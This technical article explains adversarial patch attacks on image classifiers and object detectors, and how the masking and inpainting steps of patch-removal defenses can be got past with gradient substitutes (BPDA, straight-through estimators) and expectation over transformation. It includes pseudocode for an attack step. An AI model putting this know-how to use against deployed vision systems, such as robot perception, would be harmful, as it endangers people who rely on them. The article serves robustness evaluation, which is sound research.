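# Attacking Patch Removal Defenses Through Their Non-Differentiable Masking and Inpainting Steps

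## Adversarial patches, removal defenses and gradients that carry no information

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker has chosen to make a vision model fail. Most adversarial examples change every pixel by an amount too small to notice, whereas a patch changes one area by any amount and leaves the rest of the image alone. People can see the patch, but they may take it for a sticker. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a banana on a tabletop, and the image classifier VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had trained the sticker over many images, positions, sizes and rotations, so an attacker can use it without knowing anything about the scene.

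Patches can be small. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) used squares of 42 × 42 pixels in images of 299 × 299, about 2% of the area, and kept them off the main object. Its reusable patches, placed in the corner of 100 images not used in training, made the classifier Inception v3 misclassify 78.9% of the time. More recent work targets robots whose vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) built a fixed patch from only the opening frames of a robot's run. The patch sharply reduced robots' task completion rates in simulation and on real machines.

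One common defense against adversarial patches is to find the patch, cover it and pass the repaired image to the original model. Patch removal does not require retraining the model, and it often scores very well in tests. Those scores are hard to interpret because the covering step also cuts off the gradient signal that most attacks use to improve the patch.

### What the attacker may do

Call the clean image x₀. Let r be a map with 1 at each pixel of the patch region and 0 elsewhere, and let z be the patch's content. The attacked image is then

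x = (1 − r)x₀ + rz

with every multiplication done pixel by pixel. *CertMask* (2025), which proposes a defense with a mathematical guarantee, sets the problem up in this form and lets z be anything at all, though it assumes a rectangular patch of known size. The attacker may not touch the pixels outside the region or the model's weights. Some versions of the threat model also let the attacker pick the location.

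The attacker in this literature usually has white-box access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this as full access to the classifier and the defense, except that the attacker knows only the distribution of the defense's test-time randomness, not the values drawn. In a removal pipeline, this access covers the patch detector's weights, the threshold and the method of filling the hole. Not every attack uses this knowledge. An adaptive attack targets the whole pipeline, whereas a non-adaptive attack ignores the defense and optimizes the patch against only the downstream model (the classifier or object detector at the end of the pipeline).

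Both usually rely on projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard attack on image classifiers. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels, moves each pixel a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, puts any pixel that has left the allowed range back inside it, and repeats. On a patch the update is

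z ← clip(z + α · sign(∂L/∂z), 0, 1)

where L is the loss and α the step size. In the original setting the projection kept every pixel within a tiny distance of its starting value. A patch has no such limit, so the projection only keeps the pixel values valid. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, ran 200 steps of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough for a pixel to cross the whole range twice.

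Confidence in PGD rests on an experiment in which Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark for evaluating defenses. But the experiment used ordinary networks, where the gradient points towards higher loss. If a defense removes the gradient, PGD's failure is not evidence that adversarial inputs are rare.

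### One image through a removal pipeline

Suppose the toaster sticker fills a 42 × 42 square of the 299 × 299 banana photograph, or 1,764 of its 89,401 pixels. The patch detector, often a segmentation network, gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1 for belonging to a patch, say about 0.9 on the sticker and 0.05 on the table. The pipeline then sets the hard mask M to 1 at every pixel whose score is above a threshold and to 0 everywhere else. Liu and colleagues and Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *PatchZero*, both set the threshold at 0.5.

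The detector may miss a few pixels along the sticker's edge, so designers tend to enlarge the mask. PatchZero grows it by a few pixels. Segment and Complete looks for every square that roughly agrees with the ragged mask and covers all of them. Next comes the fill, c, which replaces the masked pixels: black in Segment and Complete, the mean colour of the dataset in PatchZero, and in other pipelines new content that an inpainting model generates from the surroundings. The cleaned image is

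x′ = (1 − M)x + Mc

and the downstream model receives x′, a photograph of a banana next to a plain square, and with luck outputs "banana". (Xu and colleagues write the mask the other way round, with 1 for the pixels to keep.)

Patch removal works well when the mask is right. Xu and colleagues tested this by giving the pipeline the true location of the patch. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, their undefended classifier scored 81.62% on clean images and 14.35% under PGD patches covering 2% of the image. With the true mask it scored 81.42%, only 0.2 points below its clean accuracy. On RESISC-45, a set of aerial scenes, they used patches covering 9% of the image. Accuracy was 92.9% on clean images, 3.0% under attack and 87.8% with the true mask. The remaining gap is probably due to losing a larger part of the scene. In both cases nearly all of the robustness depends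 on the patch detector, which is usually a neural network that an attacker can try to fool.

### How researchers score a defense

For classifiers, the measure is robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) defines it by the worst case, so an image counts as correct only if no allowed patch at any allowed location changes the answer. Nobody can compute that worst case exactly for a large network, so researchers run an attack and count the images still classified correctly. The attack may miss a patch that works, so the measured figure is only an upper bound, and it can be a very loose one. When Chiang and colleagues attacked two early removal defenses again, this time taking the preprocessing into account, robust accuracy fell from about 70% and 50% to around 10%.

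Object detectors output boxes with labels and confidence values, so they are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP) instead of plain accuracy. A predicted box counts as correct if its label is right and it overlaps the true box enough, commonly with an intersection of at least half the union of the two. Lowering the confidence cutoff finds more objects but lets in more false boxes. Average precision summarizes that trade-off for one class of object, and mAP is its mean over the classes. Liu and colleagues measured an mAP of 49.0% for an undefended detector on clean images from the COCO dataset and 14.4% when each image carried one 100 × 100 patch. As with accuracy, mAP under a particular attack is only an upper bound on robustness, because a stronger attack could lower it.

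A defense's accuracy at locating patches is a poor proxy for either score. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defenses in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* and found that NAPGuard, which uses a trained patch detector, drew the most accurate masks. NutNet, which uses a generative model to spot unusual regions, drew masks of only average accuracy but protected the object detectors best.

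### Why a masked patch receives no gradient

Write sᵢ for the detector's score at pixel i and τ for the threshold, so that Mᵢ is 1 when sᵢ > τ and 0 otherwise. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the cleaned pixel x′ᵢ, which the downstream model supplies as usual. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches an input pixel k is

∂L/∂xₖ = (1 − Mₖ)gₖ + Σᵢ gᵢ(cᵢ − xᵢ) ∂Mᵢ/∂xₖ + Σᵢ gᵢMᵢ ∂cᵢ/∂xₖ

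The leading term describes the direct path, in which an unmasked pixel passes into the downstream model. The ∂M term describes how pixel k changes the mask, and the ∂c term describes how it changes the fill.

If pixel k lies inside the mask, the direct term is zero because 1 − Mₖ is 0. The fill term is also zero if the fill is black or a mean colour, which do not depend on the image, or if it comes from an inpainting model that uses only the unmasked surroundings. Only the mask term remains. Because of the threshold, M takes only the values 0 and 1, so its derivative is zero wherever no score is exactly τ, and does not exist where one is. If the mask covers the whole patch, every pixel of the patch therefore has a gradient of exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD adds nothing, and the patch is unchanged after 200 steps.

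Suppose an attacker finds a change that lowers the scores on the sticker from 0.93 to 0.60. This is progress, since a little more of the same change would bring the scores below the threshold. But the mask and the cleaned image stay the same, so the loss does not change at all. The loss jumps only when a pixel's score crosses the threshold, say from 0.51 to 0.49, and the pixel reappears in x′. A partly masked patch does get a gradient, but only on its exposed pixels and only through the direct route, so PGD can optimize the exposed pixels but gets no information about how to expose more.

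The zero gradient is correct. The pipeline erases the current patch and any small variation of it, so the loss is flat there. But the gradient gives no information about more distant patches, including any that score below τ and also fool the downstream model. PGD can therefore get the same zeros from a defense that has no such patches and one that has thousands.

The non-adaptive attack avoids the zero gradients by differentiating only the downstream model. The resulting gradient is usable, but it leaves out the defense, so following it doesn't deliberately lower the patch detector's score. The finished patch therefore tends to look like the patches the detector was trained on.

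### Obfuscated gradients

Researchers had already used the term gradient masking for defenses that lack gradients useful for building adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues introduced the term obfuscated gradients for cases where the defense's design causes this, so that gradient attacks fail even though adversarial inputs exist. They examined nine defenses from one 2018 conference that were claimed, without proof, to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues' attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. None of the nine dealt with patches, but all three kinds of obfuscation the paper describes occur in removal pipelines.

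Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, typically because some operation has no useful derivative. Thresholding is a simple example, and the steps that enlarge a binary mask or fit squares to it have the same effect. The 2018 study also examined thermometer encoding, which compares each pixel value with several thresholds and records the results as a string of zeros and ones. Its designers' own attack left an encoded CIFAR-10 classifier at 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0% with backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which uses the true thresholds in the forward pass and the gradient of a smooth substitute in the backward pass. The simplest form of BPDA, the straight-through estimator, computes the gradient as if the step returned its input unchanged.

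Stochastic gradients arise when a defense draws random numbers on each run, so a gradient computed from one draw can be misleading about the next. A removal pipeline has this problem when it uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing random noise, to locate the patch or fill in the removed area. The 2018 example was a defense by Xie and colleagues that resized and padded each image at random. Accuracy was 32.8% under the strongest attack they tested, and they dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Averaging the gradient over many draws, known as expectation over transformation (EOT), reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

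Gradients can vanish or explode when a defense repeatedly feeds a network's output back into it, because the unrolled loop is an extremely deep network. In patch removal defenses, the likely source is generative inpainting, since a diffusion inpainter runs its network many times to produce one image. PixelDefend used a generative model to clean images before classification. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was reported as 46% but fell to 9% under an attack that approximated the gradient instead of unrolling the loop.

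With diffusion models, the obstacle is often the amount of computation required. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) notes that exact gradients through such a model take a great deal of time and memory, which is why attackers commonly treat the cleaning step as if it returned its input unchanged. Heavy computation is weak protection, though. Athalye and colleagues point out that if two defenses are otherwise equally robust, taking ten times as long to attack does not make one more robust.

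A high score under attack doesn't show whether a removal defense removed the patch or only stopped the attacker's optimizer. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues shows how easily the two can be confused. They found that adaptive attacks got past many of the defenses. They attribute PAD's survival to its large and complex segmentation model, through which gradients are hard to optimize, and they say DIFFender did better than NutNet because the randomness of its diffusion model complicates the attacker's training. Both explanations concern the difficulty of optimizing a patch, which doesn't give a reason to think that no working patch exists.

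Zheng and colleagues give a different account of two other defenses, Zmask and Jedi. Zmask looks for abnormally strong activations inside the network, and Jedi looks for regions of high entropy, which contain dense, irregular detail. They argue that a patch needs these properties to work, so an attacker who suppresses them to escape detection ends up with a weaker patch. If that is right, better gradients would not help the attacker much. But the claim covers every possible patch, while the evidence comes from the patches that a particular attack found.

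## Replacing the gradient of a threshold, a mask and a random step

When a patch removal pipeline returns only zero gradients, an attacker can substitute another gradient. The substitute is a guess about which changes to the patch would eventually make the attack succeed, and some guesses are much worse than others. A claim of robustness to "an adaptive attack" therefore means little unless the reader knows which gradient the attacker used.

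### Backward-pass differentiable approximation

Backpropagation runs through a network twice. The forward pass computes the output and the loss, and the backward pass multiplies the derivatives of the steps together, from the last step to the first. Nothing forces the two passes to use the same functions. BPDA exploits this. Write q for the real step, which runs in the forward pass, and q̃ for the smooth stand-in that supplies the derivative. If f is the rest of the network, so that the defended model is f(q(x)), the approximate gradient is

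∂L/∂x ≈ J(x)ᵀ ∇ᵤL, with ∇ᵤL taken at u = q(x)

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of q̃, and ∇ᵤL is the exact gradient of the loss with respect to the real step's output.

Athalye and colleagues found that the stand-in often has to stay out of the forward pass. When they used it in both directions, their attack on PixelDefend stopped working and their attack on thermometer encoding became many times less effective. An input that fools the network with q̃ in place of q may not fool the real one. With the real step in the forward pass, the attacker always measures the loss of the actual pipeline. A patch that succeeds there has beaten the defense, however crude the stand-in was, but a failed attack is inconclusive. The attack also needs more iterations, because each step goes in a slightly wrong direction.

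Thermometer encoding is an example of a threshold step whose gradient can be replaced. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, one digit per level. In the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each digit's jump with a ramp that has slope 1 if the pixel is above that level and 0 if it is below. Against a thermometer-encoded model also trained on adversarial examples, an attack using this ramp lowered accuracy from the reported 80% to 30%.

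The simplest stand-in is the identity, q̃(x) = x, which passes the downstream model's gradient at the cleaned image back to the input unchanged. This requires q(x) to be close to x, as it is for JPEG compression. Athalye and colleagues also used the identity against a defense that drops random pixels and restores them from the rest, though they had to average over the random choices as well, as described below. The strongest defenses in that group had kept more than 60% accuracy in their designers' tests, and the attack reduced it to 0%. Patch removal differs from that defense because a removed patch looks nothing like its fill, whereas the image restored from dropped pixels stays close to the original everywhere.

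### The direct term and the mask term

With a constant fill, the fill term of the pipeline's gradient drops out. For a single pixel of the cleaned image, x′ = (1 − M)x + Mc, that leaves

dx′/dx = (1 − M) + (c − x) · dM/dx

Here 1 − M is the direct term and (c − x) · dM/dx is the mask term, which splits further into the slope of the threshold and the slope of the detector's score s:

dM/dx = dM/ds · ds/dx

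The detector is usually an ordinary network, so a white-box attacker can compute ds/dx exactly and needs a substitute only for dM/ds. How much of the derivative is correct depends on where the attacker puts the substitute.

Some attackers replace the gradient of the whole pipeline with that of the identity. This sets dx′/dx to 1, which is the direct term for an unmasked pixel, and drops the mask term. The approximation is nearly right outside the mask. Inside it, x′ equals c whatever x is, so the premise that x′ is close to x fails. The average difference over the image can still be small. The toaster sticker covers 2% of the photograph, so if its pixels differ from a black fill by 0.5 on average, x′ differs from x by only about 0.01 per pixel overall, but all of that difference is in the region the attacker controls.

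The failure also produces a recognizable patch, a pattern of fully saturated colours. As long as the mask covers the whole patch and nothing in the pipeline is random, the cleaned image is the same at every step, with a blank square in place of the patch. The downstream model's gradient is then the same at every step too, so each patch pixel moves steadily towards 0 or 1 and stops there. Nothing in the procedure lowers the detector's score, so the patch can only get past the detector by luck.

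An attacker can instead replace only the threshold's derivative. The straight-through estimator (STE) sets dM/ds to 1, which gives a mask term of (c − x) · ds/dx. A sigmoid substitute uses the derivative of the smooth curve σ(k(s − τ)), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) and the attacker picks the slope k. Both methods leave the direct term unchanged and make the mask term nonzero.

For a whole image, with gᵢ again the loss gradient at cleaned pixel i, the STE's mask term at input pixel k is

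Σᵢ gᵢ(cᵢ − xᵢ) · ∂sᵢ/∂xₖ

The factor gᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ) estimates how much the loss would rise if pixel i reappeared. Where the estimate is positive, the attack lowers the detector's score. Where it is negative, the attack raises the score, which helps the defense keep that pixel hidden. The estimate can be poor because it extrapolates the gradient from the fill colour to the patch colour and treats each pixel separately, although a patch probably works through many pixels at once. An STE attack can therefore fail even where a working patch exists, though its search does use the detector.

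### Where the straight-through estimator comes from

*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) studies how to train networks whose units output a hard 0 or 1, which poses the same obstacle as attacking a hard mask. It uses a method Geoffrey Hinton proposed in a 2012 lecture, backpropagating through the threshold as if it were the identity. Bengio and colleagues named this the straight-through estimator and called it clearly biased. Its gradient has the right sign for a single layer of units, but this is not guaranteed when the gradient passes back through more layers, as it does in most patch detectors. The estimator still had the lowest test error of the seven methods they compared on handwritten digit recognition, where binary units switched parts of a network on and off. Its error was 1.39%, against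 1.60% for the runner-up.

Bengio and colleagues used units that turn an activation into a probability with a sigmoid before making the binary choice, much as many patch detectors do before applying a threshold. The estimator can keep the sigmoid's derivative or skip it, and they got better results by skipping it. An attacker has a further reason to consider skipping it, because the sigmoid is almost flat when a detector's score for a patch is close to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic the score can round to exactly 1, which makes the computed derivative zero and removes the gradient again.

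The name has since become ambiguous. According to *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), some researchers use it for the crude replacement of a derivative by a constant and others for an estimator with a probabilistic derivation. In work on attacks, Athalye and colleagues use it for the identity in place of a whole preprocessing step, as do Ding, Wang and Jin (2019) in *advertorch v0.1*, a software library whose wrapper lets a user make that replacement in one line. Two attacks that are both called "straight-through" can therefore push the same pixel in opposite directions, so here the STE always means the identity at the threshold only.

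According to the same work on binary networks, if a smooth stand-in is the cumulative distribution function of some random variable, its gradient approximates the true gradient of a network with that kind of noise. The STE's mask term would be correct if the defense drew its threshold uniformly between 0 and 1 on each run. The sigmoid's mask term corresponds to a threshold that varies around τ with a spread of roughly 1/k. The slope k therefore sets how far a score can be from the real threshold and still produce a usable gradient. A smaller k gives usable gradients farther from the threshold but approximates the real defense less accurately.

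There is no theory for choosing the best stand-in for a given defense. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), networks trained with the identity as the stand-in in the hidden layer stayed below roughly 93% test accuracy. Networks trained with a different estimator in that layer, and a straight-through estimator kept in the output layer, exceeded 98%. *MuProp* (2015) describes the straight-through estimator as biased but low in variance and reports an unbiased method that clearly beat it on some tasks. Both papers study training, so the numbers do not carry over to attacks, but the results suggest that evaluating a defense with only one stand-in gives weak evidence.

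### One pixel by hand

Let the image be a single pixel x between 0 and 1, and let the detector's score be s = σ(4(x − 0.5)), so brighter pixels look more like a patch. The mask M is 1 when s is above 0.5, which happens when x is above 0.5, and the defense then replaces the pixel with 0. The attacker wants to make the cleaned pixel x′ as large as possible. Since any x above 0.5 becomes 0, the best choice is x = 0.5, which gives x′ = 0.5.

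At x = 0.8, the score is σ(1.2) ≈ 0.77, so M = 1 and x′ = 0. The direct term of the gradient is 1 − M = 0. The mask term is (0 − 0.8) · dM/dx, which is also 0 because the true dM/dx is 0. The true gradient is therefore 0, and a gradient step leaves x unchanged.

Replacing the whole pipeline with the identity gives a gradient of +1, so the attacker raises x to 0.9 and then to 1.0. This moves x further from the threshold, and x′ stays at 0.

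The STE uses the detector's derivative, ds/dx = 4s(1 − s) ≈ 0.71, so its mask term is −0.8 × 0.71 ≈ −0.57. The sign is now useful because it leads the attacker to darken the pixel until it is no longer masked. A sigmoid of slope 10 has the value σ(10 × 0.27) ≈ 0.94 here and the derivative 10 × 0.94 × 0.06 ≈ 0.60 with respect to the score, so its mask term is −0.8 × 0.60 × 0.71 ≈ −0.34. This value assumes the hard mask in the forward pass. Using the soft mask in both passes would add a direct term of 0.06, for a total of about −0.28.

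| Backward pass | Direct term | Mask term | Gradient at x = 0.8 | Path with signed steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True derivative | 0 | 0 | 0 | stays at 0.8 |
| Identity for the whole pipeline | 1 | dropped | +1 | climbs to 1.0, still masked |
| STE at the threshold | 0 | −0.57 | −0.57 | reaches 0.5, then alternates between 0.6 and 0.5 |
| Sigmoid of slope 10 | 0 | −0.34 | −0.34 | reaches 0.5, then alternates between 0.4 and 0.5 |
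| STE that also skips the detector's sigmoid | 0 | −3.2 | −3.2 | passes 0.5, then alternates between 0.2 and 0.3 |

Follow the STE attack. It goes from 0.8 to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and at 0.5 the score no longer exceeds the threshold, so the pixel reappears and x′ jumps from 0 to 0.5. Now the direct term is 1 and the mask term is −0.5 × 1 = −0.5, for a total of +0.5. The attacker steps up to 0.6, and the mask closes again. There the gradient is about −0.58, which sends the pixel back to 0.5, and the cycle repeats. (This assumes exact arithmetic. Rounding in a real program can change which values alternate.)

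From step 3 on, the pixel alternates between 0.5 on odd steps and 0.6 on even steps. A 200-step attack that reports only its last value would therefore give x′ = 0, a total failure, even though it beat the defense on step 3. The attacker has to keep the best value found along the way. This matters even more for the version that skips the detector's sigmoid, which passes through the best point and then settles well below it. A stand-in's gradient balances out at a point that depends on the stand-in, and the real x′ may be highest somewhere else.

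The defense in this example does help, since it limits the attacker to at most 0.5, compared with x′ = 1 without it. But an evaluation that used only the identity from this starting point would have overstated its robustness, making the limit appear to be 0.

The starting point also matters. From x = 0.2, the identity attack passes through 0.5 as it climbs, and recording the best value so far would save that point. Finding a useful combination by chance is much harder with a 42 × 42 colour patch, which has 5,292 values instead of one.

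Instead of using stand-ins, an attacker could measure the slope by changing the input slightly and running the pipeline again. At x = 0.8, a change of 0.1 in either direction leaves x′ at 0, so the measured slope is also 0. The change must bring x down to 0.5 to affect x′. Bengio and colleagues also note that perturbing N quantities separately takes N times as much computation as ordinary backpropagation. The STE relies on the detector's score, which changes smoothly even while the mask stays the same.

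### One attack step in pseudocode

The listing below computes one update of the patch. The stop_gradient operation returns its input unchanged and has derivative zero. Standard deep learning libraries provide it under various names.

```
x = (1 - r) * x0 + r * z                 # paste patch z into clean image x0
total = 0
repeat n times:                          # n = 1 if nothing is random
    s = detector(x)                      # exact derivative
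    hard = 1 where s > tau, 0 elsewhere
    soft = s                             # STE; or sigmoid(k * (s - tau))
    M = hard + soft - stop_gradient(soft)
    x_clean = (1 - M) * x + M * c
    total = total + loss(model(x_clean), y)
if total > best_total:
    best_total = total
    best_z = z
z = clip(z + alpha * sign(gradient of total with respect to z), 0, 1)
```

In the line that defines M, the two soft terms cancel in the forward pass, which leaves the hard mask. In the backward pass only the middle term has a derivative, so M has the gradient of the stand-in. To run the identity attack instead, the attacker would delete that line, use the hard mask and replace x_clean with x + stop_gradient(x_clean − x).

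Each step between the threshold and the fill, such as the fitting of squares in Segment and Complete, needs its own stand-in. Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, tested a chain of stand-ins on a defense that changes every input by running a small attack against a second, simpler network. Each step of this inner attack takes the sign of a gradient, and the sign function has no useful derivative, so they replaced it with a smooth curve. The smoothed gradient found adversarial examples when the defense used one or two inner steps but hardly any when it used more than four, which they attribute to approximation errors that build up from step to step. A defense can therefore look robust just because attacking it requires a long chain of stand-ins.

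### Averaging over random draws

Against a pipeline that draws random numbers, expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average loss. If ω is the random draw, the attacker follows

∇ E[L(x, ω)] = E[∇L(x, ω)] ≈ (1/n) Σⱼ ∇L(x, ωⱼ)

with n independent draws ω₁ to ωₙ. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, devised it for objects that a camera may see from any side. They optimized the surface colours of a 3D-printed turtle over random distances, angles and lighting, and an image classifier then labelled it "rifle" in 82% of 100 photographs. The draws there stood for the outside world. Later attackers applied the same formula to randomness that a defense adds on purpose, and *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) includes a wrapper that averages a classifier's predictions and gradients over a chosen number of random transformations.

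The attack should make fresh random draws at each step. Xie and colleagues, whose defense resized and padded images at random, had tested it against an attack that used a small fixed set of resizings. Athalye and colleagues concluded that this attack had overfitted to the set, and their own attack sampled from the full range. Fresh draws can take a lot of computation, so the turtle's makers averaged over batches of 40 views but reused up to 80% of each batch, leaving at least 8 new views.

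An attack on a randomized defense can also be stronger if it averages over the randomness inside each step instead of averaging finished adversarial images. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-attacked thirteen published defenses, including one that blends each input with random other images before classifying it. Its designers had run several separate attacks and averaged the resulting images, which doesn't correct the faulty gradient each attack followed, and the model kept about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over the random blends inside every step and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the defense.

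Averaging the gradient over n random draws reduces its variance in proportion to 1/n, so halving the typical error takes four times as many draws, and each draw requires another forward and backward pass. Published attacks differ widely in how many draws they use. Athalye and colleagues found that 10 draws per step were enough against a defense that randomly switches off units inside the network. Tramèr and colleagues used 40 against ME-Net, a defense that drops random pixels and reconstructs the image. Xiao and Zheng used 500 to test their own defense, which starts its inner attack from a random point.

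Those 500 draws made a thorough attack slow in 2019. The attack took 50 steps, so each image needed 25,000 gradients. Every draw also required the 13 steps of the inner attack, which added 325,000 gradients of the small network per image. Xiao and Zheng report that their defense classifies 10,000 images in 17 seconds. At that speed, the forward passes alone would take about five days for an attack on 10,000 images.

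### When the random step also contains a threshold

EOT relies on swapping an average with a derivative, and the swap fails if the function jumps at a place that depends on x. A threshold is such a jump. Change the one-pixel defense so that it draws its threshold uniformly between 0 and 1 on every run. The mask now covers the pixel with probability s, and the average output is (1 − s)x. At x = 0.8 the slope of this average is 0.23 − 0.57 = −0.34, so the attacker should darken the pixel. (The match with the slope-10 sigmoid is a coincidence.)

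EOT with exact gradients gives a different answer, +0.23, because the gradient is 1 in runs where the pixel escapes and 0 in all others. The attacker therefore brightens the pixel, which makes the mask more likely to cover it, and more draws would not help. With the STE inside each draw, the gradient is 0.43 when the pixel escapes and −0.57 when it does not. The average is −0.34, which is exactly right in this case. An attacker facing a random step with a threshold in it therefore needs BPDA inside each draw and EOT over the draws. The pseudocode does this when n is larger than 1.

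In the example, the gradient estimate from a single draw has the wrong sign whenever the pixel escapes, which happens 23% of the time. Averaging 10 draws reduces this to about 1.3%. Single draws would still work eventually, because more than three in four steps go the right way, so an attacker with limited computing power can use fewer draws per step and take more steps. However, an attacker cannot pick the best patch from one noisy run, because a lucky draw can make a poor patch look excellent. The attacker should compare candidates on a new set of draws.

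Attacks on ME-Net became stronger when BPDA was combined with EOT. The defense's designers had attacked it with BPDA alone, using the identity in place of the whole preprocessing step. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced that attack on CIFAR-10 and measured 35% accuracy, or 50% for a version also trained on adversarial examples. Adding EOT with 40 draws reduced accuracy to 15% and 32%. They also called the original use of BPDA coarse, since ME-Net's random dropping of pixels has an exact derivative and only the reconstruction needs an approximate one. In a removal pipeline too, an attacker can differentiate the detector and the blending exactly and approximate only the threshold's gradient. However, a removal pipeline's mask depends on the patch, so a poor approximation can lose the mask's contribution to the gradient, which doesn't arise in ME-Net because it chooses which pixels to drop independently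 of the image.

Attackers can also average gradients over noise they add themselves, even when the defense has no randomness. Tramèr and colleagues used this against k-Winners-Take-All, a defense that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and so breaks the loss into many small plateaus. They averaged over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the input in each of 100 steps, and accuracy fell to 0%. This would probably work less well against a fully masked patch, because every gradient in the average is zero unless the mask misses the patch in some of the copies.

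Averaging removes noise but not bias, so a large n cannot correct a bad stand-in. Xiao and Zheng tested whether 500 draws were enough and concluded that they were. With a mild version of their transformation, more draws strengthened the attack until it levelled off, and with the version they recommend, the number of draws made no difference. This supports their conclusion as far as noise is concerned, but an average that converges to the wrong direction also levels off.

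Another of their experiments shows why this is a real possibility. They attacked eight versions of the defense using EOT with the identity as the stand-in, and measured the distance between the average transformed image and the original as the largest change to any pixel. Accuracy on clean images was about 82% for all eight. Accuracy under attack was 30.6% at an average distance of 0.005, 46.4% at 0.067, 62.3% at 0.130 and 80.5% at 0.272. Xiao and Zheng took the rise as growing robustness and advised designers to make the distance large. But the identity is a worse stand-in the further the output moves from the input, so a weakening attack would produce the same rise. Inside a removed patch, a pixel can change by as much as 1.

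## Checks that separate a robust defense from a failed attack

Accuracy under attack can rise because the defense improved or because the attack got weaker. An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no allowed patch can change the answer for a given image, so the share of certified images is a lower bound. If an attack breaks 30 of 100 images and a certificate covers 40 others, robust accuracy is between 40% and 70%. Without the certificate, it could be between 0% and 70%.

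Chiang and colleagues compute certificates with interval arithmetic. They let every pixel inside the patch take any value from 0 to 1 and carry that range through the network. If the true class still has the highest score in the worst case, no patch at that location can succeed. They repeat the calculation for every location. The ranges are wider than what a real patch can reach, so the method fails to certify some images that are safe. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) instead restricts each internal feature of the network to a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. Its guarantee holds against any attack algorithm and for a patch anywhere in the image, even on top of the object, provided the patch is a single region no larger than an assumed size.

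Pipelines built around a trained patch detector usually have no certificate, so only the upper bound is available. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a negative goal because a defender must show that no attack works, and a single successful attack is enough to refute the claim. They also say that surviving non-adaptive attacks is necessary but far from sufficient.

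Researchers can tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy by combining attacks image by image. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another breaks images 21 to 50. Each attack alone leaves 70% accuracy, but only 50 images survive both. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting this combined figure. In this example, reporting only the strongest single attack would make the defense look 20 points better.

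### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that an attack may not be working properly. They had in mind attacks that change every pixel slightly, so the signs look somewhat different for patches.

A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one, because the iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it. In a removal pipeline, a tie is also suspicious. An identity attack on a fully masked patch follows the same gradient throughout, so one large step and 200 small ones produce the same patch.

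**Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, so its attack should do at least as well. Thermometer encoding had 80% accuracy under the white-box attack in its original evaluation, but adversarial examples made on a different model reduced it to 67%. The same check applies to adaptive and non-adaptive attacks on removal pipelines. An adaptive attacker can start from the finished non-adaptive patch and keep it if nothing better turns up, so the adaptive attack should never do worse. Tramèr and colleagues treat even similar results as a warning sign.

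**Unbounded attacks fail to reach 100% success.** A patch's pixel values are already unrestricted, so the relevant limit is its area. If the patch can cover the whole image, the attacker can replace a photograph of a banana with one of a toaster. The pipeline then either classifies the toaster or blanks everything, so accuracy should fall to almost zero. Tramèr and colleagues found this sign of a failed attack in a defense that combined several networks using error-correcting codes. The defense kept nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by 0.5, which is enough to turn any image uniformly grey. Its designers had cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, even though the curve never reached zero.

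**If random search succeeds where gradients fail, the gradient attack is too weak.** Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points. For patches, crops from other photographs and patches made for other models are probably better candidates than random noise. If random search also fails, that is only weak evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails one time in a billion.

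If the defense is random, a successful attack needs checking too. Tramèr and colleagues tried random perturbations on a classifier built from generative models, and its accuracy on handwritten digits fell below 50% after a few thousand trials. Much of this drop came from the classifier's own randomness, since it also misclassified unmodified images 5% to 10% of the time. Athalye and colleagues avoided this problem when attacking random resizing by also counting an attack as successful only if it worked in 10 out of 10 runs.

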